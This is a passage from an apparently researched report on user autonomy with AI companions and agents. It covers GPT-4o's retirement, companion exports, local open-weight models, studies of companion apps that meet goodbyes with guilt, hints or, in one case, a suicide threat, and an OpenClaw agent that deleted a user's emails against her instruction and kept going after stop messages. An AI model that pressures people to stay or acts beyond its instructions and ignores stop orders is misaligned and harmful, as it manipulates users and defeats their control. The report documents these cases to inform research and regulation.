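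| 14 January 2027 | Scheduled its shutdown in the API | No ordinary customer |

OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of the second removal. It said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). That percentage probably understates how many people wanted the model, because free users could not choose it. If, for example, one user in twenty had a paid plan, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, so 0.1 percent could still be about 700,000 people.

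People who missed GPT-4o could also reach it through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Willison predicted that some users would move to chat services that offered GPT-4o this way. However, the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT, a model called ChatGPT-4o, was soon removed. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a community-run tracker, lists its removal date as 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o was retired in ChatGPT.

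OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it will shut down the remaining versions in January 2027. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, and at least three months for specialised variants, which GPT-4o does not appear to be. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown, but that option is for businesses rather than individual users who miss the chatbot.

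OpenAI also had a reason to want people off GPT-4o. Shortly before the launch, it acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who said on TikTok that a chatbot should handle such situations more carefully, but that people who already rely on it for advice may be hurt if that support disappears without warning.

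### What the #Keep4o posts show

The protest gathered under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the 1,482 English-language posts, from 381 accounts, that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded them all. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described practical dependence on it, for example in a creative business.

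Lai suspected that losing a choice, and not only the model, had turned private disappointment into a campaign. One post read, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." To test this, Lai used lists of words and phrases to score each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described losing a choice. Posts with coercive terms such as "forced" or "imposed" scored 3. Lai used other lists to identify rights-based protest, which includes demands for consent or a say in the company's decisions, and relational protest, which uses the language of grief, friendship and betrayal.

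| How the post described lost choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only implicitly (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| In coercive terms (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that mentioned lost choice in any form and in 14.9 percent of the others. The difference for relational protest was not statistically significant. Lai concludes that a sense of lost choice led people to express their grievances as claims about rights, rather than simply making them more emotional.

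Nearly all of the difference comes from the 31 most coercively worded posts, 16 of which made rights claims. People who stated plainly that OpenAI had taken away a choice made such claims no more often than people who barely mentioned choice. With so few posts, the true rate among the most coercively worded ones could easily be anywhere from about 35 to 68 percent. Even that range assumes the posts were independent, which is doubtful because ten accounts wrote 28 percent of the whole collection, and the busiest wrote 79 posts. A few prolific people could therefore have had a large effect on the result.

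The study also cannot show that losing the choice caused the protest. Everyone in it was reacting to the same removal in the same week, so Lai could compare only how people wrote about it. Someone who tends to see consumer disputes in political terms will probably describe a change as "forced" and also demand rights, whatever made them angry. The two measures are also close in meaning. Lai kept the word lists separate but counted language about choice and consent as rights-based protest, so some association was likely from the start. Lai accurately describes the numerical results as associations, but goes beyond them in calling the removal of choice a "key catalyst".

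Lai's observation that few posts described moving to another service has a similar problem. Lai suggests that people who saw their companion as inseparable from ChatGPT could not imagine leaving, and so could only protest. But anyone who had happily switched to Gemini had little reason to post under a hashtag that asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, so the sample would have missed most people who left quietly.

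Researchers would need to compare similar users who lost the model under different conditions to find out whether a choice would have prevented the protest. There is some experimental evidence on advance notice, but not on choice. In an experiment cited in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), Kim and colleagues ended people's conversations with an immersive AI either suddenly or after a warning. The warning reduced feelings of loss, particularly among people who were more attached.

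### Why an exported companion may not feel the same

Soulmate, a smaller app for creating AI companions, shut down in September 2023, before GPT-4o was withdrawn. Al-Sibai, in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*, reports that users learned of the closure about a week ahead. Banks (2024), in *Deletion, departure, death*, put open-ended questions to 58 users in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death. Most also coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform.

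These people had a practical exit, but whether it felt like one depended on what they thought their companion was. According to Lai's summary of Banks's findings, people who saw the companion as something portable, such as an idea or a set of data, could try to "reincarnate" it elsewhere. Those who saw it as part of the Soulmate app grieved for something they could not get back. For them, the same file could therefore be a keepsake rather than a way to move the companion.

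The second group had a point, because an export contains only text, not the model that processes it. A chatbot's reply depends on both the model and the text it receives, which includes the conversation, stored memories and instructions. A different model given the same memories may remember a user's birthday but joke, comfort and disagree differently. One #Keep4o post described a companion named Rui who was not himself without GPT-4o.

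*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reports that some members of a Reddit community for AI relationships found their companions unrecognisable after the move to GPT-5, even though their accounts had not changed. Members advised each other to keep logs or PDFs of important conversations. About 22 percent of the community's discussions of models were about a companion's personality drifting while the model supposedly stayed the same.

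In July 2026, new Chinese rules banned AI services that induce emotional dependence, and ByteDance's assistant Doubao closed its custom characters. Users had three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before ByteDance deleted them. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a woman who had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character based on her former boyfriend. She moved it to Maoxiang and paid for another copy on a different platform, but neither felt the same. Another user gave up on Maoxiang because it showed adverts and its AI easily fell out of character.

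Sixth Tone spoke to people who were grieving, so its article is weak evidence of how many users were satisfied with their copies. Banks's survey ended too early to show how people felt about a recreated companion months later. Together, the two sources suggest that many people want an export and that some of them will find it inadequate.

An inadequate export may still be better than none. Do, Yuan and colleagues studied 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company changed or closed an AI companion. They compared Reddit users' language before and after each one, using other communities to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards. Several of these reactions were worse where the company had given users less help with the transition. Such help included data exports and continued access to the old version.

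This does not prove that an export would have helped, because companies that offer one may also differ in other ways, such as giving users better explanations. The researchers included changes other than closures and complete losses of access only if there was a documented negative reaction, so the results cannot show how often companies change a companion without upsetting anyone. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of such losses and also found associations rather than proof of cause. It notes that much of the evidence on distress comes from what people write online, not from clinical assessments.

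Keeping a companion is also not always best for its user. The woman who modelled one on her former boyfriend told Sixth Tone that the conversations had become an addiction and kept her from moving on. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that ending such a service is not harmful in itself and is sometimes essential, but becomes traumatic when companies cut people off without support. An exit that supports autonomy would let people decide how to end the relationship as well as how to preserve it.

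### Moxie, a robot that needed its maker's servers

When a device depends on a company's servers, the owner can lose the use of something they have paid for. Moxie, a companion robot made by Embodied, taught children social and emotional skills through play. Embodied closed its servers in January 2025 after running out of money. According to AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children*, refunds, repairs and warranties ended, but families on payment plans still owed the remaining instalments. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025) describes videos of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend.

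Parents had little choice even before that. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* noted that they could withdraw consent for Embodied to collect their child's data, but that doing so would stop the $800 robot from working.

Embodied did leave owners a way to keep the robot running. *OpenMoxie Release*, the company's letter to customers, introduced free software to do many of the jobs its servers had done. Owners had to install a final update on the robot before the servers shut down, then set up OpenMoxie on a computer at home. Embodied offered no technical support, warranty or future updates, and directed people with questions to a Reddit forum.

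DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a public copy of the project, lists what an owner needs:

- a computer on the same wireless network as the robot
- Docker, a program that runs packaged software
- an OpenAI account with credit to pay for speech recognition and chat

This arrangement let owners set Moxie's schedule, leave out activities their child disliked and write simple conversations of their own, but they lost the parents' phone app and some of the newer activities. The larger limitation is that owners need an OpenAI account. Embodied called OpenMoxie "locally hosted", and the program that coordinates the robot does run at home. But Moxie still needs OpenAI's servers to understand speech and hold a conversation, so its owners depend on OpenAI instead of Embodied.

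According to its instructions, OpenMoxie uses OpenAI's Whisper model to turn speech into text. OpenAI plans to shut down the API version, whisper-1, on 26 February 2027. Any copy of OpenMoxie that still relies on it will need new code by then, or the robot will no longer recognize what children say. A programmer could avoid the problem by running Whisper at home, because OpenAI has published the model for anyone to download.

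Few parents could do that work themselves. *Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's messages and owners' reactions online, and concluded that the shutdown had shifted the emotional, technical and communicative burdens to parents. A parent had to explain to a child why a friend might stop talking, and also install server software before a deadline. OpenMoxie was a real exit for families who had the right skills or got help from a stranger on Reddit, but probably not for many others.

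### Open weights and the memory a model needs

A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers its developer sets through training. If the developer publishes them, the model has open weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The term is narrower than "open source", which usually implies that people can also get the code or data needed to build the model. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

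The main practical question is whether the model fits in the computer's memory. A byte is eight bits, so the space for the parameters is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes of memory, or about 4 GB. Developers often publish parameters at 16 bits, which would take 16 GB. Reducing the number of bits is called quantisation. It works like rounding, since 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. This saves memory but can make the model's answers worse.

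| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 20 GB | 10 GB |
| 35 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |

These figures are minimums. Quantised files also store scaling factors that make the rounding more accurate, and the operating system needs memory too. The model also needs working memory to store intermediate results for every token, or piece of a word, in the conversation. In a fairly typical 8-billion-parameter design, each of the 32 layers stores two sets of 1,024 numbers per token at 2 bytes per number, which comes to about 131,000 bytes per token across all layers. A conversation of 32,000 tokens, very roughly 24,000 words, would take another 4.2 GB, slightly more than the model itself at 4 bits.

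Years of chats would not fit in the working memory of an ordinary laptop, so a user who hopes to rebuild a companion from them would have to give the model a summary or use software that looks up relevant passages. Either method can lose details, as can memory transfers between chatbots.

Hardware companies' guides give an idea of what people run at home. AMD's *OpenClaw Lemonade Server* calls for about 10 to 30 GB of free disk space, enough for 20 to 60 billion parameters at 4 bits each. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* uses a 4-bit Qwen model with 35 billion parameters as an example, and recommends smaller models for graphics cards with less memory. The "A3B" in the Qwen model's name means that it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, which makes it faster, but all 35 billion still have to be in memory.

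Users could not switch to a local copy of GPT-4o, because OpenAI did not release its weights. Publishing them when it retired the model would have given users the most complete exit possible. But OpenAI would have given away a commercial product, and it could never have corrected the released copies of a model with known weaknesses around delusion and dependency. Many users could not have run the model anyway. OpenAI has not disclosed its size, but if it had 200 billion parameters, the weights alone would take up 100 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter.

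### What a local copy secures

The clearest benefit of a local model is continued access. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model will still run if the developer stops promoting it, replaces it or goes out of business. Nobody can swap it for a successor or change its personality without the user's knowledge. If a local companion seemed different, the people in *My Boyfriend is AI* who worried about drift could rule out a change by the provider. The cause would have to be the settings, the surrounding software, the conversation or chance.

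This protection only helps people who choose an open-weight model before they become attached to it. It also needs some upkeep, because running the weights requires a program, an operating system and a graphics driver, any of which may stop working with the others after an update. A careful user would back up the program as well as the weights.

The second benefit is that data can stay on the device. In NVIDIA's example, the agent sends its requests to an address on the user's own computer, so a conversation with the model need not pass through any company's servers. A user could then discuss a health problem without wondering who might review the chat or train on it. But the program around the model may still search the web, synchronise files or report usage statistics, and "locally hosted" software such as OpenMoxie can still send what a child says to a cloud service. Testing the assistant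 offline does not reveal what it sends once it is reconnected.

### What it does not secure

A local copy stays as capable as it was on the day of the download. By late November 2026, the gpt-oss models were more than 15 months old, and endoflife.date listed no newer open-weight model from OpenAI. The company had released several generations of closed models since then, up to GPT-6.2. Other developers have published newer open models, so the age of gpt-oss alone does not show how far behind a home user is. Memory is a more lasting constraint, because a company with a data centre can run a model far too large for a laptop. Even an excellent small model will therefore usually compete with larger ones.

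How much this matters depends on why someone wants a local model. It may matter a great deal to a programmer who needs the best available help with difficult code. But many #Keep4o users were asking for an older model instead of a newer one, and one wrote that they didn't care whether the replacement was smarter, so a model that never changes would have suited these users well.

The lack of updates is also a drawback for these users. If a developer discovers that a model encourages delusions or gives dangerous medical advice, it can correct the version on its own servers but not the copies people have already downloaded. Regulators can't reach those copies either. China's rules closed Doubao's characters in a day, but a character on someone's own computer would have kept running. Adults who resent such rules may see this as an advantage, but that is harder to argue when the user is a child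 or is becoming more isolated.

Local models also shift security work from the company to the user. The provider's staff no longer have access to the conversations, but anyone who steals an unencrypted laptop might. Software that accepts connections from other devices needs particular care. The OpenMoxie instructions advise owners to use a reasonably secure network with a firewall, but their author describes a personal setup that lets devices connect anonymously, and admits that this is generally a bad idea when a paid account is attached. Many owners who know less about the software would probably take the same shortcut.

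The remaining obstacle is that local models are hard to set up. AMD's guide offers two installers and warns that they are not interchangeable. NVIDIA's guide tells people to edit a configuration file if they did not choose a model provider during setup. These tasks are small for a developer but would stop many of the people who lost Soulmate or GPT-4o. A company could make a local model as simple to install as any other app, but users would then depend on that company to maintain it.

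### Does a local model support autonomy?

A person who runs a local model can refuse a replacement, which ChatGPT's customers could not do in August 2025. That is a good reason to expect some gain in autonomy, but the research on lost companions has not tested this expectation. Lai counted kinds of protest, Banks asked people about their loss, and Do, Yuan and colleagues measured expressions of distress. None of them used a validated autonomy scale or compared users of local and hosted models.

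People who already run models at home are probably more technically confident than average, so a fair comparison should start with people who have never used one. Researchers could give a random half of them a computer with a local model installed, and everyone would keep their usual chatbot. After six months, the researchers could ask both groups how much choice they felt they had in using AI, and record which tasks people had moved to the local model and whether the model still worked.

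The study would be most informative when a provider next retired a popular model. If people with a local copy continued the tasks or conversations they cared about, while the others had to accept the replacement, the copy would have worked as an exit. If most had stopped using it months earlier because it was slow or awkward, it would not have protected them in practice. The study would also need to record time spent on maintenance, since people would have less freedom in other ways if maintenance took up much of their free time.

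## Companion chatbots that answer a goodbye with pressure to stay

Closing a chatbot app usually takes one tap, but people often say goodbye first, as they would to a friend. Some companion apps respond by trying to make them feel guilty, asking a question or hinting that there is more to say. An expert checking such an app for a clearly marked exit would find one and could miss this pressure, because it appears only in the conversation.

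Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how companion chatbots reply to goodbyes in 2025. In three sets of conversations, users said goodbye about 11 to 23 percent of the time, and more often after longer chats. A goodbye matters commercially because it shows that a user is about to leave while they can still read a reply. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), two of the apps in the study, Chai and Replika, have millions of active users. De Freitas had earlier found that about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions.

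### How six apps replied

The researchers held 200 short conversations with each of six apps. After four coherent exchanges, they sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", chosen at random from a fixed list, and recorded the answer. They used new profiles or fresh chats each time so that nothing stored from one conversation could affect the next. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they picked popular characters at random. Two people then checked every answer for six manipulative tactics.

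| App | Farewells that drew a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the first five apps. The share across all 1,200 farewells is lower, at 31 percent, because it includes Flourish, a mental health and wellness app that served as a contrast. Flourish's result shows that a chatbot can hold a friendly conversation and still accept a goodbye. It is weaker evidence that a wellness purpose explains the lower rate, because Flourish is only one app and may also differ from the others in its model and instructions. Neither Chai nor Talkie is a wellness app, yet Chai's rate was less than a quarter of Talkie's.

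The test does not show that any company planned these replies, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open. A developer may have instructed the model to keep people talking, or training may have favoured replies that did so. Other users wrote some of the characters and may have made them jealous or needy. The cause makes little difference to the person trying to leave, but it affects the remedy, since a company can delete an instruction more easily than it can retrain a model.

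### What the replies did to people

To test whether such replies keep people in a conversation, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they built on OpenAI's GPT-4. After a message that the required time was over, each participant sent one of three farewells. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics from the apps. A prominent "End Conversation" button then appeared, and participants could click it and confirm, or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

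In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | not applicable | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
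| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used two tactics. The sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3 percent and was not part of the experiments.

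All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The study's best-known result, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent after the hint. That was about 3.4 extra messages, containing 15 extra words in total, over an extra 82 seconds. The ratio is so large because the neutral group averaged only 0.23 messages, which means that at most 23 percent of the group wrote anything.

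People seemed to stay out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. In a third experiment, with 1,160 adults, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment of continuing stayed at about 57. The effect was just as large after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so it did not depend on building a relationship first.

Anger explained part of the response to the other tactics. Angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, which fits short retorts such as telling Jessie she was being creepy. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In about 75 percent, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 percent they were polite about it. Some reassured Jessie as they left. The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence that the tactics work,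 because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but could only measure the feelings that followed.

The ratings of intent to quit suggest that competition would discourage only some of these tactics. People reported a much stronger intent to quit an app that described grabbing them by the arm or implied that they were hurting it. The hint kept people longest but raised their intent to quit no more than a neutral goodbye did. A company that looked only at usage and cancellations would therefore have a reason to drop those two tactics and keep the hint.

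### Evidence about a stated intention

Most researchers who study exits have to infer what people want, for example from how often they press a mute button. A goodbye removes much of that uncertainty because the person says they are about to leave, and researchers can see whether they do so after the product replies. De Freitas and colleagues chose the replies at random, so the difference in behaviour must come from the product's design. This makes the study unusually direct evidence about user autonomy.

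An important limitation of the experiment is that participants said goodbye because they were required to. Some may have wanted to keep chatting, and others may have thought that answering Jessie was part of the paid task. Because participants were randomly assigned, such people can't account for the whole difference between groups, but the size of the effect could be quite different among people who decide for themselves to end a conversation.

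A person can also change their mind for good reasons. If a friend says you have left your keys on the table, staying another minute serves your own goals. The friend gives you a reason, whereas Jessie only suggested that she had one. Influence that respects autonomy should still work once the person understands it, and the hint does badly on that test. According to a research summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity. At least some of the effect therefore seems to depend on users not recognising what the message is for.

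None of the experiments used a validated autonomy scale or asked people the next day whether they were glad they had stayed. An app company could easily collect that evidence by randomly varying how its chatbot responds to a goodbye and following up with users who had agreed to take part.

### Are a few extra messages a small harm?

One objection is that 82 seconds is not much, and for an adult having an ordinary evening chat, that seems right. Someone who met the most effective tactic once a day, and always reacted as the participants did, would lose about eight hours a year, or under three hours with the least effective tactic. Even these figures may be too high, because real users would probably learn to ignore a line they had seen many times.

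A companion chatbot's farewell can make a user doubt a decision to leave for good. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. She said her companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". When she logged back in years later for the study, it told her it had missed her.

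Another woman tried to break up with a possessive Character.AI chatbot that someone else had based on a character in a book. It told her it would kill itself if she left. She did leave, so her exit would look successful if measured in minutes or messages. But the threat frightened her, and she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker call such designs "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns", meaning that they exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship to benefit the product. Their interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, because they recruited some participants by approaching people who had posted about their companions online. But the interviews do suggest that the experiments could miss an important effect of guilt. Guilt did not explain why participants in the experiments kept talking to Jessie, but they had only known it for 15 minutes. Several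 of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed felt responsible for a companion's feelings, and guilt might be much harder to ignore for people as attached to a chatbot as some users were to GPT-4o.

Pressure to stay may also be worse for people who already use a chatbot more than they want to. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that designs that distort people's sense of time and of their choices become more powerful when combined with social cues, such as appearing to care. People trying to cut down most need the product to let them go when they try to leave. *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that people reached closure more easily when they had ended the relationship themselves and the ending was clearly final. A companion that begs users to reconsider, or greets them years later as if nothing had happened, makes the ending less final.

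There are reasons not to ban every reply that prolongs a conversation. A chatbot should respond if a user's goodbye suggests that they may harm themselves, and some people enjoy stories in which a character pleads with them to stay. Neither case justifies making companions plead with everyone by default. An app could accommodate both by handling crises separately and giving users a command that always lets them leave the story.

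### The older obstacle of cancelling a subscription

Companies were making subscriptions hard to cancel long before chatbots pressured users to stay. In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership programme. JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025) reports that the agency accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their knowledge and making cancellation difficult. According to California Insider, internal documents cited by the FTC show that Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after the Greek epic about a long siege.

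The case went to trial on 22 September 2025 and settled on the fourth day. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime, offer a way to cancel that is similar to signing up, and pay for an independent monitor. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing. According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), the company says it had already made these changes, in some cases years earlier.

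The case helps answer the objection about small harms. PBS reports that automatic refunds were limited to $51 per person, while a separate claims process, which covered the cancellation problems, was open to more than 30 million customers. Few people would sue over $51, but the total was large because the same design affected so many customers. A companion app with millions of users also exposes many people to the same design. The comparison is limited because a Prime customer who gave up on cancelling kept paying, whereas a chatbot user who stays another minute may lose only that time.

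The European Union has addressed part of the problem with a general rule that, since 19 June 2026, has required online sellers to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal button. K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026) explains that consumers already had 14 days to withdraw from many online contracts, but that companies often hid the procedure behind confusing forms. Hogan Lovells adds that people often had to write emails or work their way through customer support. The new process has two steps and, according to the Belgian lawyer De Smedt, is meant to make leaving a contract as easy as entering one.

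The rule covers digital services and applies to businesses outside the EU that sell to consumers there, according to Mondaq. Someone in France who regrets subscribing to a companion app a week later should therefore find a button to withdraw, provided the contract carries a right of withdrawal. The button is only for exercising that right, so it does not help a person who wants to cancel after a year, and it does not affect what the companion says when a user ends a free chat.

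Conversation is also harder to inspect than a cancellation process. An official can click through a company's screens, count the steps and require fewer of them. A chatbot may pressure the user to stay after some goodbyes but not others, so the official has to send many and judge the replies, much as De Freitas and colleagues did.

### Which chatbot laws cover leaving

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, identify four common subjects: telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to signs of suicide or self-harm, and preventing chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Ease of leaving is not one of them. Lawmakers who have addressed it have mostly done so as part of protecting minors, though China is an important exception.

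| Law | Status | Whom it protects | What it requires when someone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | All users | The service must stop promptly and not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction |
| Washington's House Bill 2225 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Known minors, and users of chatbots aimed at minors | Reasonable measures against simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment |
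| Oregon's companion law | Takes effect in 2027 | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | No message that simulates emotional distress |
| New York's S9051B | Signed on 28 October 2026 | Users under 18 | No specific exit rule identified, but limits on simulated emotions in general |

The most detailed American provision is in Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026). It applies when a user wants to end a conversation, spend less time on the app or delete an account. Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm, calls the bill the first legislation with prohibitions of this kind, and Hunton, another firm, notes that individuals can sue under it. Oregon's rule, which Morgan Lewis (2026) describes, covers a narrower range of messages but defines minors more broadly.

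New York instead restricts many emotional features for minors at any point in a conversation. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the sponsor's memo mentions chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, to guilt them into staying longer. Critics say the law is so vague that it could also restrict tutoring and homework tools. A rule that applied only after a goodbye would be easier to follow, but it would not cover pressure earlier in the conversation.

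These American rules would have protected few people like those in the experiments, whose average age was over 40. They may also miss the tactic that worked best, because a companion that mentions "one more thing" is not simulating distress, loneliness or guilt. Washington's bill lists its examples under a broader ban on manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, and a court could decide that this ban covers the hint. Oregon's wording leaves less room for that argument.

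China's rule covers every tactic in the study because it focuses on the user's request instead of the chatbot's tone. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must offer convenient ways to exit, such as an on-screen control, a voice command or a keyword. The firm thinks the rules are unlikely to reach providers based abroad. The maximum fine is about $30,000, which a large company could easily afford, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

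The wider Chinese rules had a downside for people who did not want to leave, including the Doubao users whose custom characters closed in July. Quartz (2026) reports that Alibaba also alerted users of its Qwen chatbot to a similar change. Both companies were probably responding mainly to the limits on emotional dependence, not to the duty to let people leave. A regulator that wants only to stop manipulative farewells could adopt the Chinese exit rule without the other rules.

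### How to test for a clean exit

Enforcing any of these laws will require repeatable tests, which researchers have begun to build. Among other behaviours, *CompanionSafe* (2026) checks whether a chatbot coercively prevents a user from ending, pausing or leaving an interaction. In one scenario, a tired customer tells a bartender that he wants to pay and walk home, and asks not to be talked into staying. Such a test can be repeated on each new model, but it measures only what the chatbot writes, not how long a person would stay.

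*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses an AI evaluator to look for cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence and other "engagement hooks". Unlike Washington's list, it clearly covers the hint. However, its instructions allow these behaviours when the user has explicitly asked for a chatty friend or companion. The exception makes sense for warmth and small talk, but it could also exempt the apps where manipulative farewells are most common, even though users don't agree to be made to feel guilty for leaving just by asking for a companion.

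A better standard would treat leaving separately from the rest of the companion's personality, so that an app could be as affectionate as its user likes and still accept a goodbye. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on companion chatbots, lists "Ease of Exit" among its design requirements. It recommends letting conversations end naturally and giving users clear ways to delete memories or leave without guilt. Apps should also have a stop control outside the conversation, because a typed goodbye goes to the same model that may pressure the user to stay.

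## An email agent that could not be stopped from a phone

A stop control outside the conversation matters even more for an agent, which can keep acting while its user types. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and could not stop it by messaging it from her phone. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, her post about it drew close to 10 million views, partly because she works on making AI systems do what people intend.

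The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025. It runs on its owner's computer, where it can manage email, run other programs and browse the web, and people can connect it to chat apps such as WhatsApp (Krebs on Security, 2026). Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer.

### How the agent lost the instruction to wait

Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small "toy" inbox before she gave it her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). She explained that it went wrong because her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction (Willison, 2026).

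A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and every email an agent reads counts toward that limit. When the agent reaches the limit, compaction replaces older text with a summary. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote. This would have happened if the summary kept the task of clearing the inbox but left out the condition.

Yue was not sure that this was the full explanation. She had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but said she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent later admitted breaking her rule and promised not to do it again. Its admission is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a convincing but incorrect account of a failure.

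Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that she could have kept the rule in a memory file, which survives compaction. The agent would then have been less likely to lose the rule, but the rule would still have been text that the model could fail to follow.

Accounts of the damage differ. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reported AI failures, reports that more than 200 emails were "irreversibly deleted". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. A command in Yue's screenshot refers to moving emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover some.

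### Why the stop messages did not work

The screenshot shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next few minutes. The agent kept running commands, including one with the note "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Yue then ran to the Mac mini and ended all the agent's running programs.

OpenClaw already had a stop command, but it was easy to miss. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the earlier version ended a task only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. It treated everything else as an ordinary message. Within days of the incident, OpenClaw had added all three of Yue's orders to its list of stop phrases.

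| Message | Stopped a task before the change? | Stopped a task by the end of February? |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not do that" (Yue, 6:01) | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" (Yue, 6:02) | No | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" (Yue, 6:03) | No | Yes |
| "stop" | Yes | Yes |

Her orders may not have reached the model while it was deleting emails. According to the documentation in openskynet, a copy of OpenClaw from that spring, OpenClaw by default held ordinary messages until the current task ended and then delivered them together. It is unclear which version and settings Yue used, but if she had the default, a more obedient model would not have stopped any sooner.

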